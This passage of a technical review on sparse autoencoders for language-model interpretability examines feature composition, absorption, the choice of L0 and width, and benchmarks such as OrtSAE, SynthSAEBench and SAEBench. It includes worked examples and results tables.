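
Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues use a cheaper measure of composition. For each latent, they take the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any other, then average over all m latents:

(1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ≠ᵢ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ).

In the colour and shape example, the six separate latents score 0. The nine composite latents score 0.5, because "red triangle" and "red square" share one of their two features.

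High similarity between latents has other causes too. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) shows that absorption also produces overlapping directions. In experiments on artificial data, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that average similarity between latents was lowest at the true L0, so a badly chosen L0 can raise it. The language model itself may also represent some features, perhaps Monday and Tuesday, along overlapping directions, and an SAE that captured both correctly would get a worse score.

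The similarity of two latents' directions tracks their similarity in meaning to some extent. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.42 between it and the similarity of the latents' written descriptions. But similar directions do not establish that two latents fire on the same tokens, as *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out.

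### Training with a penalty on similarity

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) revived the idea of penalising similarity and applied it to full-sized SAEs. It adds a term to the loss of a BatchTopK SAE. The term squares each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent, then averages the squares. This avoids the trap in the toy model, because turning one of two identical latents by 45° lowers its own contribution from 1 to 0.5. Latents that point in opposite directions incur no penalty. Comparing every pair of 65,536 latents would be slow, so each training step divides them at random into groups of 8,192 and compares latents only within a group.

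The penalty should reduce absorption as well as composition. In the toy model of absorption, the child latent's direction is the sum of the parent and child features, and has a similarity of 0.71 with the parent latent's direction. The penalty pushes these directions apart. Once the child latent no longer supplies the parent feature, the parent latent has to fire again.

Korznikov and colleagues trained their main SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 70, OrtSAE had 65% less absorption than BatchTopK and 15% less composition, with slightly lower variance explained. They measured composition as the share of variance in the decoder directions that a meta-SAE could explain. Results at layer 20 of two models, also at an L0 of 70, were similar:

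| Model | Design | Variance explained | Average maximum similarity | Composition | Absorption | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 | 0.308 |
| Gemma 2 2B | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 | 0.322 |
| Llama 3 8B | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 | 0.103 |
| Llama 3 8B | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 | 0.151 |

OrtSAE explained 0.7 percentage points less of the variance than BatchTopK in both models and had less than half the absorption. At layer 12, the two scored about the same on automated interpretability, sparse probing and RAVEL. Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption than OrtSAE but worse reconstruction.

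The absorption and SCR results are the most informative, because the loss does not target them directly. The low similarity only shows that the penalty worked. The composition score is close to circular too, since a small set of meta-latents cannot summarise directions that are nearly perpendicular. The two measures of composition can also disagree. On Llama 3 8B, a ReLU SAE had a higher average maximum similarity than BatchTopK (0.517 against 0.327) but a lower composition score (0.413 against 0.461).

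The penalty may also push latents too far apart. OrtSAE's latents had an average maximum similarity of 0.112, while random directions in a space the size of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream would have about 0.09. This leaves little room for features that really are similar. Jin and colleagues object that the penalty treats all latents alike, however strongly they fire, and so may destroy rare ones. They report that adding their own activation-dependent penalty to OrtSAE improves it further.

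### Does the language model use the combination itself?

A composite latent may match a concept that the model uses. For example, a model that has learned that a red octagon is a stop sign will respond to the combination differently than to red or octagons alone. Similarly, much of the information a model stores about Einstein does not follow from his being a famous German scientist. The 45% of variance that the meta-SAE failed to explain may contain what is specific to each latent. It may also be ordinary compression error, since 2,304 meta-latents had to describe 49,152 directions.

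This defence does not cover every composite latent. In the colour and shape example, the sparsity penalty favours composite latents even when all nine combinations are equally common and a red triangle has no properties beyond its colour and shape. A composite latent is therefore weak evidence that the model treats the combination as a unit. A better test would be to add each feature to the activations separately and then both together. If the joint effect on the output differed from the sum of the separate effects, later layers would be responding to the combination. Leask and colleagues did not run this test.

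No single width was best across their practical tasks. When they predicted labelled properties from a single latent, the effect of width on accuracy differed across eight datasets. TPP scores tended to fall as SAEs got wider, though not steadily. The researchers doubt that any width yields a unique and complete set of indivisible features, and they advise trying several widths for each task.

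## Can the wrong features reconstruct better than the right ones?

Absorption and composition make an SAE's code sparser, often without changing how well it reconstructs. In *Sparse but Wrong*, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso show that when L0 is too low, a dictionary of wrong features can reconstruct activations better than one made of the language model's actual features at the same L0. The SAE can't activate a latent for every feature present, so it reconstructs better by mixing correlated features into each latent.

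The researchers use "true L0" to mean the average number of features present per input. Nobody knows this number for a language model, so they worked mostly with artificial activations built from features they had chosen.

### Five features and slightly too few latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest model has five features with perpendicular directions in 20 dimensions. Each feature is present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, called the hub here, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on these activations because that design lets them set L0 directly, including to non-integer values.

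With L0 at 2, the SAE learned all five features correctly. With L0 at 1.8, the latents for the four features other than the hub each contained some of the hub's direction, but none of one another's directions. This SAE had started from the correct solution, so training must have moved it away. When the hub's correlations with the other features were −0.4, the four latents contained a negative amount of the hub's direction.

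Mixing increased with the strength of the correlation, whether positive or negative, and there was none at zero correlation. It also increased as L0 fell, and when L0 was below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features. The pattern was noisier but still visible when the features' directions overlapped slightly, as they would in superposition.

The negative case may matter more in practice, because most pairs of concepts in language rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of the Harry Potter feature. Adding this latent to a model's activations would also push them away from Harry Potter, and a negative amount of a feature may be meaningless in the model. They suspect this helps explain why steering with SAE latents has often been unpredictable.

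### Why a small tilt lowers the error

An example with two features shows where the pressure to learn the wrong features comes from. The features have perpendicular directions u and v, and each has strength 1 when present. An SAE has one latent for each feature, and each latent's encoder template equals its decoder direction. Only one latent can fire on any input. If both features are present, the SAE has to leave one out, which gives a squared error of 1.

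Now tilt the first latent slightly towards the second feature, so that its direction becomes (u + ev)/√(1 + e²) for some small e.

| Features present | Error with correct latents | Error with the tilted latent | At e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0 | e²/(1 + e²), or about e² | 0.01 |
| Second only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | (1 − e)²/(1 + e²), or about 1 − 2e | 0.80 |

The tilt reduces reconstruction error by about 2e when both features are present and increases it by only about e² when the first is present alone. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error, however rarely the two features occur together. At e = 0.1, the average error falls as long as the first feature appears alone less than about 20 times as often as it appears with the second.

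The best tilt in this family satisfies e = r(1 − e²), where r is the number of inputs with both features divided by the number with only the first. If the first feature appears alone on 20% of inputs and both appear on 5%, then r is 0.25 and the best tilt is about 0.24. The average error falls from 0.050 to 0.038, although neither latent detects any feature better than before.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that in the two-feature case, the SAE with the lowest average error mixes the features. A further theorem covers any number of perpendicular features and a TopK SAE with k active latents. If some inputs contain more than k features, there must be inputs on which one latent fires while another feature is present without its own latent. Let P be the share of inputs on which this happens for a given pair, and M the average product of the two features' strengths on those inputs. As the latent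 starts to tilt towards the missing feature, the average error changes at the rate

−2PM.

The rate is negative, so the correct SAE is not even a local minimum. Training will move away from it even if it starts there.

This formula does not fully match the experiments. It favours a positive tilt for any two features that sometimes occur together. In the five-feature model, however, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with the opposite sign. The paper attributes the negative mixing to the same formula, but M is an average of products of positive strengths, so it can't be negative.

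A more likely explanation is that the proof leaves out the constant vector c, which trained SAEs add to every reconstruction. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two independent features, the second of which was present on 20% of inputs. The latent learned the first feature correctly, and the constant supplied 0.2 of the second feature on every input. Because the constant already supplies this average, the latent only has to correct for departures from it. If the second feature is present on 30% of the inputs where the latent fires, adding 0.1 of its direction gives the lowest error, and if it is present on 10% of them, subtracting 0.1 does. If the features are uncorrelated, the latent has nothing to correct, which is what the experiments found.

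The same paper shows that an SAE with too few latents in its dictionary mixes features for a similar reason. In both cases the cause is reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the pressure to use fewer latents. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the general problem. Because the features are unknown, training compares the rebuilt activation with the original activation, which is already a mixture of features. A set of wrong latents can match this mixture without matching any of the features in it.

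### The correct dictionary on the frontier plot

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a larger model, with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, to test how much worse the correct features reconstruct the input. The most common feature was present on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%. The features were randomly correlated, and the true L0 was 11. An SAE trained at an L0 of 11 learned every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for the most frequent features were especially distorted.

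They then built a ground-truth SAE by hand, using the true feature directions as both its encoder templates and its decoder directions. They set its L0 to 5 as well and compared the two SAEs on 100,000 inputs. The trained SAE, with the wrong features, had a mean squared error of 2.73, 44% lower than the ground-truth SAE's 4.88.

Some of that gap may come from a learned constant vector rather than from mixing. Such a constant can supply the average of the features that an SAE leaves out, and the ground-truth SAE doesn't have one. Giving it one would have made the comparison fairer. The ground-truth SAE still wouldn't reconstruct best, though, since the five-feature SAE started with the right latents and training changed them.

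The trained SAEs had lower error than the ground-truth SAE whenever L0 was below 11. The correct dictionary would therefore rank below dictionaries whose latents barely resemble the features on a sparsity–reconstruction plot. Researchers who compared SAEs at too low an L0 would reject a training method that recovered a language model's features perfectly.

This undermines the usual reading of the frontier more than the earlier examples do. Gao and colleagues' infinitely wide SAE also scores perfectly without finding any structure, but nobody can build it. The 50-feature SAEs have an ordinary design and exactly as many latents as there are features, and the activations they reconstruct really are sparse sums of perpendicular directions. Even so, below the true L0, a design can score better either by finding better features or by mixing them more effectively, and the plot doesn't show which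 it did.

### Too many active latents

Setting L0 above the true value also produces mixtures, but at an L0 of 18, the 50-feature SAE still had many correct latents alongside the mixed ones. With that many active latents allowed, the correct dictionary reconstructs almost perfectly, but other dictionaries can reconstruct just as well, so minimizing the error favors neither the correct dictionary nor the others.

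This difference affects how easily an SAE can recover from a wrong L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two SAEs whose L0 moved gradually to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps and then stayed there for 5,000. The SAE that started at 20 ended up with the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents, probably because they had settled into a local minimum. This suggests starting with a high L0 and lowering it during training.

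The diffuse phase that Plascencia found in ReLU SAEs looks like an extreme case of an L0 that is too high. As the L1 penalty increased over the first four of five settings, the typical feature's best match rose from a cosine similarity of 0.47 to 0.73. At the largest penalty it fell to 0.58, while the share of active latents increased from 45% to 48%. A stronger L1 penalty therefore doesn't reliably bring L0 closer to its true value.

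The right L0 doesn't guarantee the right features, either. Korznikov and colleagues had set L0 to its true value of 20 in the experiment where most designs recovered very few features, though TopK recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data. The features' directions overlapped considerably in that experiment but not at all in the 50-feature model.

### Looking for the right L0 in a language model

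In a language model, researchers need a sign of mixing that they can measure without knowing the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions, taken over all pairs of latents:

c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j.

If a common feature leaks into many latents, those latents all share part of its direction. Suppose the true features are perpendicular and two latents, each with a unit-length direction, contain amounts a and b of the same extra feature. Their similarity is then ab instead of zero, so 0.3 of the extra feature in each gives a similarity of 0.09. The absolute value matters because amounts with opposite signs give a negative similarity, which would otherwise cancel positive ones in the average.

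In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed close to 11 when the features had to share 40 dimensions. For SAEs with only 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present on an input. The latents were also cleanest at that L0, though still somewhat mixed because the dictionary was too narrow. So the right L0 depends on the dictionary width as well as on the activations.

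To test the measure on real activations, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0. They also measured sparse probing accuracy on more than 100 labelled tasks. In Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum. In layer 5 of Gemma, it was high at low L0, fell sharply as L0 increased, and then stayed nearly flat over a wide range. In both models, probing was most accurate at an L0 of about 200, just above the level below which c_dec rose sharply.

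For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they estimate that the right L0 is around 200–250. Most of the SAEs they checked on Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring SAEs, had an L0 below 100. If the estimate is correct, researchers have usually compared designs in the range where mixing features improves the reconstruction score.

However, the estimate rests on agreement between two indirect measures. Probing from 16 latents at once may favour a high L0, because a probe can combine several imperfect latents. In the first-letter experiments on the same model, which used very few latents per letter, F1 peaked at an L0 of 100 or less. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves consider c_dec better at ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low than at finding an exact optimum.

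There may not be a single best L0. At an L0 of 750 in layer 12, most projections of activations onto the decoder directions were closer to zero than at 200, which suggests less mixing, but a separate group of projections was very large. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this L0 was too high for some latents and still too low for others. A language model might also represent features at every strength down to almost nothing, and the true L0 would then depend on how strong a feature must be to count as present.

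JumpReLU SAEs were less affected by a high L0 than BatchTopK SAEs. At layer 12, their c_dec rose much less and their probing accuracy was much better. Because each latent has its own threshold, some may stay selective while others fire more often. In the 50-feature model, JumpReLU SAEs trained with Anthropic's version of the method stayed close to the true L0 over a wide range of penalties. A plot at matched L0 values would not show this useful property.

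### A benchmark with 16,384 known features

Fifty perpendicular features are much simpler than the features of a language model. *SynthSAEBench*, also by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, describes a much larger artificial dataset for comparing SAE designs. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so every feature's direction overlaps with many others. A typical feature has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

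The features also have some of the structure that causes trouble for SAEs:

- A few are very common and most are rare, with frequencies between 40% and 0.05%.
- About two-thirds of them (10,880) belong to 128 trees, in which each parent has four children. A child can be present only with its parent, and never together with a sibling.
- A child's strength increases with its parent's.
- Weak random correlations link features across the whole dataset.

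The true L0 is 34. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of features, because SAEs for language models almost certainly have too few latents as well.

Because the true features are known, the benchmark can score the latents' directions and firing separately. For directions, it pairs latents with features one to one to maximize total similarity, then averages the absolute cosine similarities. This average is called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), and it equals 1 if every latent points exactly along its own feature. For firing, the benchmark measures how well each latent detects the feature closest to it. It reports precision (the share of the latent's firings that are correct), recall (the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects) and F1, which combines the two. Several latents could score well by detecting the same feature, so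 the benchmark also reports how many different features the latents match.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each value. Raising L0 improved recall and lowered precision, as it did for first-letter latents in Gemma 2 2B. No design was close to perfect at any L0. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1, about 0.88, but reconstructed poorly.

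Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect each of these features linearly, but the SAEs fail to extract it. The comparison is fairly generous to the classifiers, since an SAE has to find the features without labels.

JumpReLU and BatchTopK nearly tied on this benchmark, most closely at L0 values of 20 and 25. This does not necessarily conflict with JumpReLU's advantage in Gemma 2 2B, which appeared at L0 values of several hundred. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained JumpReLU differently in the two papers, using the original method for the benchmark and Anthropic's for the language model.

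The benchmark offers some support for the theory of mixing on a larger scale. Strengthening the correlations between features raised variance explained for every design except Matryoshka SAEs, while F1 fell slightly. But MCC showed no clear trend, and the effects were small compared with those of crowding. In data with so much hierarchy and overlap, random correlations may add little to the problems SAEs already have.

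Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound on difficulty. Its features are the kind that SAEs look for, each with a single fixed direction, so a design that fails here is unlikely to work on a language model. Real features may be harder to recover, because some concepts, such as the days of the week, seem to be arranged in a circle and have no single direction.

But the benchmark could also be harder than a language model in some respects, because nobody knows how crowded or correlated real features are. These settings can change how designs rank. When feature strengths varied very widely, ordinary L1 SAEs had the highest MCC, although they did poorly on the standard settings. A good result on the benchmark is therefore evidence about one plausible kind of data. The benchmark is most useful for exposing failures that nobody could confirm in a language model.

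### Matching Pursuit: the best reconstruction and poor features

The clearest such failure involves a design with an unusual encoder. An ordinary SAE calculates every latent's reading from the original activation at once. A Matching Pursuit SAE selects latents one at a time:

1. It finds the latent whose decoder direction has the largest dot product with the activation.
2. It subtracts the activation's component along that direction.
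3. It repeats the process on the remainder until it has made a set number of selections.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, introduced this design to capture features that a single linear reading might miss, such as a child feature that might be easier to detect once the SAE has removed its parent. They tested it on artificial data with 11 parent features, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption, and Matryoshka SAEs distorted the relations between siblings. Only Matching Pursuit recovered the whole structure, as long as siblings' directions did not overlap too much.

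On activations from four vision models, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance than the other designs at similar sparsity. Costa and colleagues took this as indirect evidence that Matching Pursuit SAEs find features that other SAEs miss. They presented the design as a tool for studying one kind of structure rather than as a superior SAE.

Later tests do not support that reading of the reconstruction scores, at least for language models. In *Training matching pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025), Chanin trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at L0 values of about 85 and 265. The Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at both values, but they did clearly worse at sparse probing with either one latent or 16, and they had much more absorption. Chanin notes that these results come from only a few SAEs and are not a rigorous analysis.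 Some of the Matching Pursuit SAEs also took about 24 hours to train, compared with about two for an ordinary SAE.

On *SynthSAEBench*, where all the features are known, Matching Pursuit again had the highest variance explained but poor MCC and F1. So on this data, its extra reconstruction did not come from real features that the evaluation overlooked. That explanation is harder to rule out in a language model, where the labelled tasks may miss some real features.

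Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the same features but reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256. This makes the features' directions overlap more, which should make them harder to read. As the number of dimensions decreased, the other designs explained less variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more, even though its MCC and F1 fell. The researchers conclude that its encoder exploits the chance overlaps between features to improve reconstruction.

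A rough calculation shows how this could happen. After a few selections, part of the remainder matches no single feature. Among 4,096 random directions in 256 dimensions, the best one will typically remove about 5% of the remainder's squared length in one step, even if it has nothing to do with the features present. In 1,536 dimensions, it will remove less than 1%. Matching Pursuit selects this best direction at every step, so having more directions per dimension gives it more ways to reduce the error without detecting a feature. Costa and colleagues' artificial data had only 20 features, so far fewer accidental matches were available.

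Some extra computation in the encoder can still help. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin reports that Anthropic's Claude ran repeated experiments on the benchmark and raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, about level with the supervised classifiers. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. One of several changes was an encoder that uses the reconstruction error to correct its initial estimates. With more than three rounds of correction, variance explained tended to rise while the latents tracked the true features less well, much as in Matching Pursuit.

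These gains may partly reflect tuning to one dataset, because Claude was optimising the same scores that Chanin reports. On language models, the new encoder failed at the setting that had worked on the benchmark, and at gentler settings any effect was too small to distinguish from noise.

Chanin also estimated how high MCC could go with 4,096 latents by training a decoder on the features' true activations, which specify exactly when each feature is present and how strongly. MCC still reached only about 0.87, so better detection can't close the remaining gap. The likely cause is the reconstruction loss, which falls when the decoder's directions shift to cover some of the 12,288 features that have no latent of their own.

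## Does a better reconstruction score predict better features across architectures?

On artificial data, an SAE can have the best reconstruction and some of the worst latents. A language model's true features are unknown, so researchers can train many SAEs under the same conditions and check whether those that reconstruct better also do better on other tests. Karvonen and colleagues did this on a large scale for SAEBench.

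The comparison covers over 200 SAEs of seven designs: ReLU, p-annealing, Gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. A Matryoshka SAE has nested groups of latents, each of which must reconstruct the input on its own. Each design came in three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target L0 values from 20 to 640. Designs with a sparsity penalty don't hit their targets exactly, so the actual values ranged from about 20 to 1,000. Each SAE was trained on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B or layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The results below are for the widest SAEs on Gemma unless stated otherwise.

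### Five tests of what a few latents can do

Besides loss recovered, automated interpretability and absorption, SAEBench has five tests based on labelled concepts or facts.

Sparse probing uses 35 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a biography belongs to someone in a given profession. For each question, Karvonen and colleagues average each latent's activation over the tokens of each text and pick the latent whose average differs most between positive and negative examples. They train a simple classifier on that latent with 4,000 texts and measure the classifier's accuracy on 1,000 others. They repeat the test with two and five latents. A classifier that reads one entry of the residual stream instead of a latent is right 65% of the time, and every SAE does significantly better.

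RAVEL tests edits to facts about cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). To move Paris to Japan, the researchers encode the activations for Paris and Tokyo and copy some of Tokyo's latent values to Paris, using a mask trained on 7,000 examples to select which ones. They decode the edited latents and insert the result into the model, which then completes prompts about Paris. The score averages how often the country changes as intended and how well the other attributes stay the same. A supervised method that learns its own directions for the edit scored 0.87.

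Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. In one version, its training data contain only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. The researchers train another classifier to detect gender and use it to find the latents that contribute most to the gender signal. They switch off 20 of these and test the biased classifier on data in which both professions include men and women. If A is accuracy on these data, then

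SCR = (A after removal − A before) / (A of a classifier trained on profession − A before).

For example, if removal raises accuracy from 60% to 81%, and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 95%, the score is 0.21/0.35 = 0.6.

Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) extends this idea to several classes, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker, each with its own classifier. The researchers switch off the latents most relevant to one class and measure how much each classifier's accuracy drops. The score is the average drop for the targeted class minus the average drop for the others. If removing the dentist latents lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the others' by 5 on average, the difference for that class is 0.25.

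For unlearning, the researchers select 10 or 20 latents that fire often on texts about hazardous biology but rarely on Wikipedia articles. They force each one to a large negative value whenever it fires. They then test the model on hazardous biology and four unrelated subjects, using only questions that it originally got right in every order of the answer options. They try 16 combinations of settings, and an SAE's result is the lowest accuracy on hazardous biology among the combinations that keep at least 99% accuracy on the other subjects.

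These tests handle reconstruction error differently. In SCR and TPP, the researchers add the SAE's error back after the edit, so the activation changes only by what the chosen latents contributed. In RAVEL they leave the error out, because adding it back often lowered the score by about 0.02. The model therefore answers RAVEL prompts from an imperfect reconstruction, which puts an SAE that reconstructs badly at a disadvantage even if its latents separate the attributes well.

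### Seven designs on eight tests

Below an L0 of 100, loss recovered separates the designs clearly. BatchTopK does best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, the first five are about equal, and only p-annealing and ReLU remain behind. The other tests give a different picture:

| Test | Best design at an L0 of about 40–200 | ReLU compared with the other designs | L0 that tends to score best |
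|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | BatchTopK (below 100) | Worst | High |
| Automated interpretability | None reported | Not clearly behind | Low |
| Sparse probing, one latent | Matryoshka, or close to it | Best at an L0 above 200 | Middle |
| Absorption | Matryoshka | Worst | High |
| SCR | Matryoshka | Worst | Middle |
| TPP | Matryoshka | Worst | High |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka | Worst | High |
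| Unlearning | None reported | Comparable | Probably low |

Reconstruction results match the other tests most closely for ReLU, which comes last on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. Researchers who used the frontier only to decide whether to replace the ReLU design would have made a good decision.

However, some of ReLU's deficit may come from shrinkage rather than worse features. Suppose a latent has exactly the right direction but fires at 80% of its feature's strength. Because SCR and TPP add the reconstruction error back, switching this latent off leaves 20% of the feature in the activation, where a classifier can still use it. In a newer design with the same direction and no shrinkage, switching the latent off would remove the feature completely.

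The ReLU result also depended on how well the researchers trained the SAEs. In the first version of SAEBench, released in December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and Karvonen and colleagues warned that pursuing better reconstruction had made absorption significantly worse. After they improved the ReLU training method, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of all. They believe the earlier result came from a high share of dead latents, which is plausible because a dictionary with many dead latents is effectively narrower, and narrower dictionaries have less absorption.

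ReLU SAEs with about 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 score highest on sparse probing with a single latent, despite having the worst reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues don't explain this. One possible reason is that the test averages activations over a whole text. Weak firings that make a latent unreliable on single tokens may do little harm in an average over 128 tokens, and may even add information about the topic.

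Among TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU and p-annealing, reconstruction scores predict little about feature quality. Karvonen and colleagues found these designs hard to tell apart on most tests other than reconstruction, even though their reconstruction scores differ clearly at low L0. Either better reconstruction did not improve the features, or the tests are too noisy to detect the improvement. Noise is a plausible explanation, because *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found SCR and TPP unreliable at their standard settings. Sparse probing scores also fall within a narrow range, so they can show only small differences between designs.

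*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* used a different interpretability test and did find differences. In this test, a language model ranks three texts by how strongly a latent fires on them, given only the latent's description. Random guessing would give the right order one time in six. The researchers grouped latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation strength on an input, and scored each group separately. P-annealed SAEs had the highest accuracy at every level of dominance (67–72%), although they are near the bottom of the reconstruction ranking. In BatchTopK and TopK SAEs, which are at the top of that ranking, the most dominant quarter of latents scored 5.9 and 5.1 percentage points lower than the rest, the largest gaps of any design compared. These comparisons mix SAEs from different collections and with different L0 values, so they are weaker evidence about the designs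 than SAEBench's curves.

Matryoshka is the clearest case where the reconstruction ranking doesn't predict feature quality. It ranks fifth on loss recovered at low L0 but leads on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL in the usual range of L0. Above an L0 of 200, it often loses this lead.

The language model also affects the results, and most of the rankings above come from one layer of one model. Reconstruction results were similar on Gemma and Pythia-160M, but the tests based on labelled concepts gave substantially different patterns, and Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents professions, spelling and demographic groups less robustly, which leaves less for an SAE to separate.

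A smaller comparison on Pythia-160M also gave mixed results. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested two designs intended to make the data determine the latents uniquely. One reconstructed better than TopK and scored higher on TPP, but TopK scored higher on SCR and very slightly higher on sparse probing. The paper points out that SCR may favour TopK because the metric involves setting latents to zero. For a TopK latent, zero means the concept is absent, which may not hold for the other designs.

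### Why comparisons need the same L0

L0 affects some test scores so strongly that it can hide the differences between designs. Suppose design A scores 0.60 on RAVEL at an L0 of 50 and 0.70 at 300, while design B scores 0.62 and 0.72. B is better at both L0 values, but a researcher who compared A at 300 with B at 50 would conclude that A was better. A would probably also have the better reconstruction in that comparison, because more of its latents would be active.

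Correlations across SAEs with different L0 values are hard to interpret. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* calculated rank correlations between loss recovered and the other scores for 246 SAEs from SAEBench. The correlation was +0.97 for RAVEL and +0.77 for TPP, but −0.56 for unlearning and −0.66 for automated interpretability. The paper explains the positive correlations by noting that an SAE has to capture a concept before anyone can edit it through the latents. It interprets the negative correlation for automated interpretability as a trade-off between reconstruction and interpretable latents.

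Both explanations may be partly right, but L0 could produce the same pattern without any difference between designs. Raising L0 improves reconstruction and scores on RAVEL and TPP, but tends to lower automated interpretability scores, which matches the signs of the correlations. Unlearning also seems to work better at low L0. The correlations don't hold L0 fixed, so we can't tell from them whether a design that reconstructs better at a given L0 also does better on the tests.

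The correlation with automated interpretability was even stronger, at −0.88, among SAEs with about 4,000 latents. This may be because a dictionary that small must have many dense latents when L0 is high, and dense latents are hard to describe. At an L0 of 640, the average latent fires on about 16% of tokens in a dictionary of 4,000 latents, but on only about 1% in a dictionary of 65,000.

Comparing SAEs at different L0s can also hide a design's problems. In the same paper, dominant latents were significantly less interpretable than the rest in five of the seven designs, all but Gated and JumpReLU. But the JumpReLU SAEs, which came from SAEBench, had a median L0 of 691. When the researchers trained SAEs at matched sparsity on artificial data with 128 known concepts, the dominant latents were significantly worse in all 15 JumpReLU SAEs. The change of data may have contributed, but L0 is the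 more likely cause. L0 doesn't explain the Gated result, since only 3 of 15 Gated SAEs had the problem at matched sparsity.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend training several SAEs of each design with L0 between 20 and 200 and comparing whole curves. No single L0 is best on every metric. Descriptions of latents tend to be more accurate at low L0. Sparse probing and SCR often score best at intermediate values, with SCR usually peaking between 20 and 200. TPP and RAVEL continue to improve above 400, outside the range that most researchers use. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 between 50 and 150 as a compromise.

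Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a low L0 forces several concepts into each active latent, which would make the concepts harder to edit separately. This fits the experiments on artificial data in which too low an L0 mixed correlated features. But such mixing should also lower SCR scores, since SCR is closely related to TPP, and SCR doesn't favour high L0 values the way TPP does. Karvonen and colleagues call this difference confusing and don't explain it.

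### Wider dictionaries

Widening an SAE also improves reconstruction without necessarily improving the features. Wider SAEs had better loss recovered and automated interpretability scores but more absorption. SCR scores fell in most designs as the number of latents grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, but generally rose in Matryoshka SAEs. ReLU SAEs were a partial exception, since their SCR scores rose from 16,000 to 65,000 latents but remained the lowest of any design.

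In several layers of two models, the Gemma Scope SAEs got worse on both SCR and TPP as their width increased, up to a million latents.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the decline to feature splitting. If a narrow SAE represents gender with 20 latents and a wider one uses 80, switching off 20 latents removes the whole concept from the narrow SAE but perhaps only a quarter of it from the wider one. Matryoshka SAEs keep general latents alongside specific ones, so a few latents can still cover most of a concept.

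A simpler explanation is that 20 latents are a smaller share of a wider dictionary, so switching them off changes less of it. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by repeating SCR with between 5 and 500 latents switched off, and designs without nested groups, apart from ReLU, still did worse at the larger width. In the gender example, 100 latents would be enough for both SAEs, so splitting alone would no longer make the wider one score lower. The remaining gap suggests a further problem, such as absorption, which leaves part of a concept in latents that also represent other things. Results for the largest budgets are harder to interpret because switching off 500 latents can also remove useful information, and the usual differences between designs no longer held at that size.

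The training setup may also disadvantage wide SAEs. SAEs of all widths were trained on the same number of tokens, so each latent in a wide SAE had fewer training examples.

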